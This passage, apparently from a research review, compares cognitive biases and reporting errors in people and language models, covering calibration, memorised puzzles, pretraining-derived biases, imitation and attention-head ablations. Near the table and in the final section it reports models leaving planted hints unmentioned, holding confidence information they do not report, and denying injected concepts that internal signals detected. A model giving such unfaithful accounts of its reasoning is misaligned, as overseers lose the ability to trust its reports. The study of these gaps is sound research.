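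Hou and colleagues could compare internal probabilities with stated confidence on enough questions in 41 models. The probabilities were more informative, scoring 0.763 against 0.569, so the models had information about their accuracy that mostly didn't reach their reports. The gap between models and people was much smaller, at 0.026, in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, so the largest models may not differ much from people.

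A second way to measure confidence is to let subjects bet on their answers. Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same bet, including Gemma 3 27B, which was right 87% of the time but always bet low. When Hou and colleagues labelled the bets A and B and swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, so their bets mostly measured a preference for a letter. The researchers didn't test people on the text versions of the tasks, so some of the differences between models and people may come from adapting the tasks to text.

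### Looking for a double dissociation

Neuropsychologists look for pairs of patients with opposite problems. If one patient has lost an ability but kept another, the lost ability may simply be harder. But if a second patient has lost only the other ability, difficulty can't explain both cases. This pattern, called a double dissociation, suggests that the two abilities depend on different processes.

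If models do better than people on one task but worse on another, the two differ in more than overall ability. Hou and colleagues' models repeated nine digits in order correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. But they repeated just three digits backwards correctly 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The likely explanation is that the digits stayed visible to the models, so they could repeat them forwards by copying. This kind of crossing pattern can therefore show that two subjects used different procedures without showing that they would do so under the same conditions.

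*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found a broader pattern in which people and models struggled with different kinds of questions. Among its three main categories, people did worst on mathematics and algorithms (76%) and best on vision (84%), while 18 models scored 98% and 83% on the same two categories. People struggled with logical deduction, which models almost always got right, but easily counted objects in pictures, which models struggled to do. The people and models answered different sets of questions, all from a pool written to make models fail, so only the order of the categories is comparable. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 human errors to the people rather than the questions, so flawed questions are an unlikely explanation for the pattern.

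A model's failure to show an effect that people show is weaker evidence. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), a model reproduced several quirks of human memory but not the tendency to remember the beginning and end of a list best. The model recognised every word on the 12-word lists, so no position could have an advantage, though longer lists might have revealed one.

This test requires one change that reduces the error only in people and another that reduces it only in models. For example, removing the letters from multiple-choice options greatly reduced GPT-3.5's bias, and lightening people's memory load reduces their position effect. To complete the test, researchers would have to try both changes on both groups.

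### Using material the model has not seen

Models' training data includes most of the famous reasoning problems, along with the errors people make on them and the correct answers. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested eight models on probability problems, each with and without reasoning. The models were nearly perfect on well-known paradoxes, with one exception. When the researchers disguised the problems but kept the mathematics, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average.

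One disguised version of the Monty Hall problem reverses its answer. In the original, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another that hides a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two thirds of the time. In the new version, sheep replace the goats, and the contestant wants the sheep that belongs to a billionaire. The host can't tell the sheep apart and opens a door hiding the ordinary one. If the contestant's door hides the billionaire's sheep, the host is certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he does so half the time. If it hides the ordinary sheep, he can't reveal it. The contestant's door therefore hides the billionaire's sheep with probability 1 / (1 + ½) = 2/3, so the contestant should stay.

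Several models wrongly said to switch. People who get the original problem wrong usually think that switching makes no difference, so these models were more likely recalling the famous solution than following the usual human intuition. But a person who had memorised the solution might make the same mistake. Some stronger models recognised the original problems despite the new wording, so rewording a problem doesn't guarantee that it is new to the model. Randomly generated facts, such as the preferences that Plunkett and colleagues invented for Macbeth, are safer.

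### Tracing the error to a stage of training

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied which stage of training gives models their biases. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instruction data, the sample requests and answers that developers use to begin post-training. They trained each model on each set three times, with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases. To measure anchoring, for example, they asked the model what percentage of a budget it would allocate, either directly or after asking whether it would allocate more than 74%.

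Models trained on the same instruction data should have similar biases if the biases came from that data, while models built from the same pretrained model should if they came from pretraining. The results fit pretraining better. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how clearly the models fall into groups, grouping them by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028, and random groups scored 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral trained by other developers showed the same pattern.

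A score of 0.104 still indicates weak groups, so much of the variation has some other source. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as pretraining text, and the experiment left out the later stage of post-training, in which people's ratings shape the answers. Other behaviours may have a different origin, such as the ability to detect injected concepts, which Macar and Yang attribute to post-training.

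Even when a bias clearly comes from pretraining, it may not have the same cause as the human bias. A model could copy the bias from text in which people display it, or the task of predicting text could produce it independently. One test would be to pretrain small models on text without examples of the bias and see whether they still develop it.

### Biases that come from imitation

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested imitation more directly with GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B, both now old. They described two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery with equal odds of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a guaranteed sum in one of the currencies. They favoured guaranteed sums in the currency that people preferred, though less so when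 this meant accepting half as much money.

Following other people's tastes can be rational, since those people might have good reasons for them. In a second study, the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who wants more money would make that choice, so it doesn't show a taste for Tenits. The models still favoured Tenits. But the prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently", which could lead a careful reader to expect a real preference.

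The models also copied behaviour that was described to them as a bias. People are loss averse if losing $10 matters more to them than winning $10. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models summaries of three reviews, which estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The models showed more loss aversion in their own decisions about lotteries when the review reported more of it. Scientific papers about human biases might therefore help to create those biases in models.

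But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of this effect may come from following that instruction. The studies also show that models imitate text in the prompt, but not where their ordinary biases came from. They do show that a model can acquire a humanlike bias from a few sentences, without whatever makes losses painful to people. Imitation doesn't always rule out a shared cause, because people also copy each other's preferences.

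### Changing the suspected cause

The strongest test is to change the suspected cause and see whether the error changes with it. Studdiford and Lupyan did this with attention heads, the components of a model that carry information between words. They looked for heads that respond to irrelevant content, such as whether a painting or a mountain is north of someone, and heads that respond to the relation itself, such as north or south. To find them, they copied each head's activations from one version of a question into another and measured how much the answer changed.

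They then switched off the heads of each kind. Switching off the heads most sensitive to content made the models' results match people's much less well than switching off random heads did. Switching off the heads that respond to relations did less damage than switching off random ones. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models reason like people because the models match patterns, and that people probably do too.

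The first half of that conclusion has good support, but switching off the content heads also lowered the models' accuracy more, so some of the lost similarity may be due to general damage. The second half is an inference, because no comparable experiment was done on people. Such an experiment might make people ignore irrelevant content, for example by replacing "stew" with a meaningless word, and check whether their errors become less like the models'.

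Researchers can test what causes position effects by changing how a network reads. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained two networks to recall lists. One read the words in order, remembered the first words almost perfectly and usually began its recall with them. The other, T5, could look at the whole list in both directions at once and was about equally likely to begin its recall anywhere in the list. Most chatbots read in order, as people do. This makes reading in order the best candidate for a shared cause among the errors discussed here, and *Bias by Necessity* argues that it is a shared cause. But a person has to hold earlier words in a limited memory, while a chatbot can normally look back at any of them, so reading in order may produce the bias differently in people and chatbots.

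### Applying the tests to four pairs of errors

| Error | A shared procedure predicts | Separate procedures predict | Evidence so far | Missing experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reasons | Both guess a plausible cause, so they miss the same unlikely causes and credit the same likely ones | People miss causes they forgot or never noticed; models leave out causes that answers of that kind don't usually mention | Shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings; Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of cases | Plant the same causes for people and models, from likely to unlikely, and compare omissions case by case |
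| Accepted swaps | Similar options and a missing record of the choice affect both in the same way | People's errors depend on memory and on reluctance to object; models' depend on the transcript and on pressure to agree | Wu's annotators left 91% of swaps unreported, while nine of fifteen models accepted at most 1.5% | Give people a written record of their choice, remove the models' record, and vary how awkward it is to object |
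| Preference cycles | Both compare options one attribute at a time, so the same options produce cycles in the same direction | Models' cycles depend on labels, prompts or a mixture of orderings | Six of Tversky's eight selected students cycled as predicted; most models' choices don't fit a single scale | Give individual people and models new gambles built like Tversky's, with new random labels each time |
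| Position effects | Limited capacity while reading in order strengthens the effect in both | People's effect depends on memory load, models' on letters or wording | Load strengthens the effect in people; wording changes its size in Gemma 4 | Vary load, wording and labels for both, using the same lists |

In the studies behind the first two rows, most of the models could still read the hint or their earlier choice, while the people had to remember or notice it. Until researchers give both the same access to this information, neither different nor similar error rates show much about whether models and people use the same procedure. Similar rates, for example, could come from people forgetting and models ignoring a line of text.

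The direction of an error is sometimes more informative than its rate. The shoppers favoured the last pair of stockings, while most open models in Buchanan and Foster's study favoured the first of two identical portfolios. "Position effect" may therefore cover several different processes, even before anyone compares people with models. Tversky's gambles are a promising test for the same reason, because comparing one attribute at a time predicts the direction of the preference cycle.

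### Covert detection and unreported signals

People's pupils widened when they saw swapped photographs, though they didn't report the swap. Some models that denied noticing an injected concept had internal signals that favoured answering "yes". In both cases, some internal process detected a change that the subject didn't report.

A second similarity is that people and models could both report more when the question changed. People identified more swaps once they knew about the trick, and one Qwen model reported more injections when its prompt included accurate information about introspection. Both results would make sense if the subject had some evidence of a change but not enough to report it, although neither rules out simpler explanations.

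The signals seem to have different causal roles. In Macar and Yang's account, the model's signal helps produce the report by suppressing a default "No". Pupil size didn't predict which swaps people would report, so it may be a side effect of surprise or effort. A closer human counterpart to the model's signal would be brain activity that leads to a report when it is strong enough, but pupil measurements can't show this.

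The reasons for silence may also differ. Many of the people thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, whereas the model's "No" seems to come from a trained habit of denial. Both responses depend on what seems appropriate to say, but a person who keeps quiet can usually explain why later. There is no comparable evidence that the model noticed the injection and chose not to mention it.

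So far, the errors people and models make are similar mainly in outline. A better comparison would give both the same kind of task and vary only the incentive to report a swap. Researchers could pay people for each swap they report and fine them for false alarms, changing the amounts between rounds. For models, they could rewrite earlier choices and vary how strongly the prompt discourages false alarms. If subjects stay silent because their threshold for reporting is strict, correct reports and false alarms should rise and fall together as the incentive changes, while the internal signal stays the same. If the signal grows when the incentive to report increases, the subject has become better at noticing swaps.
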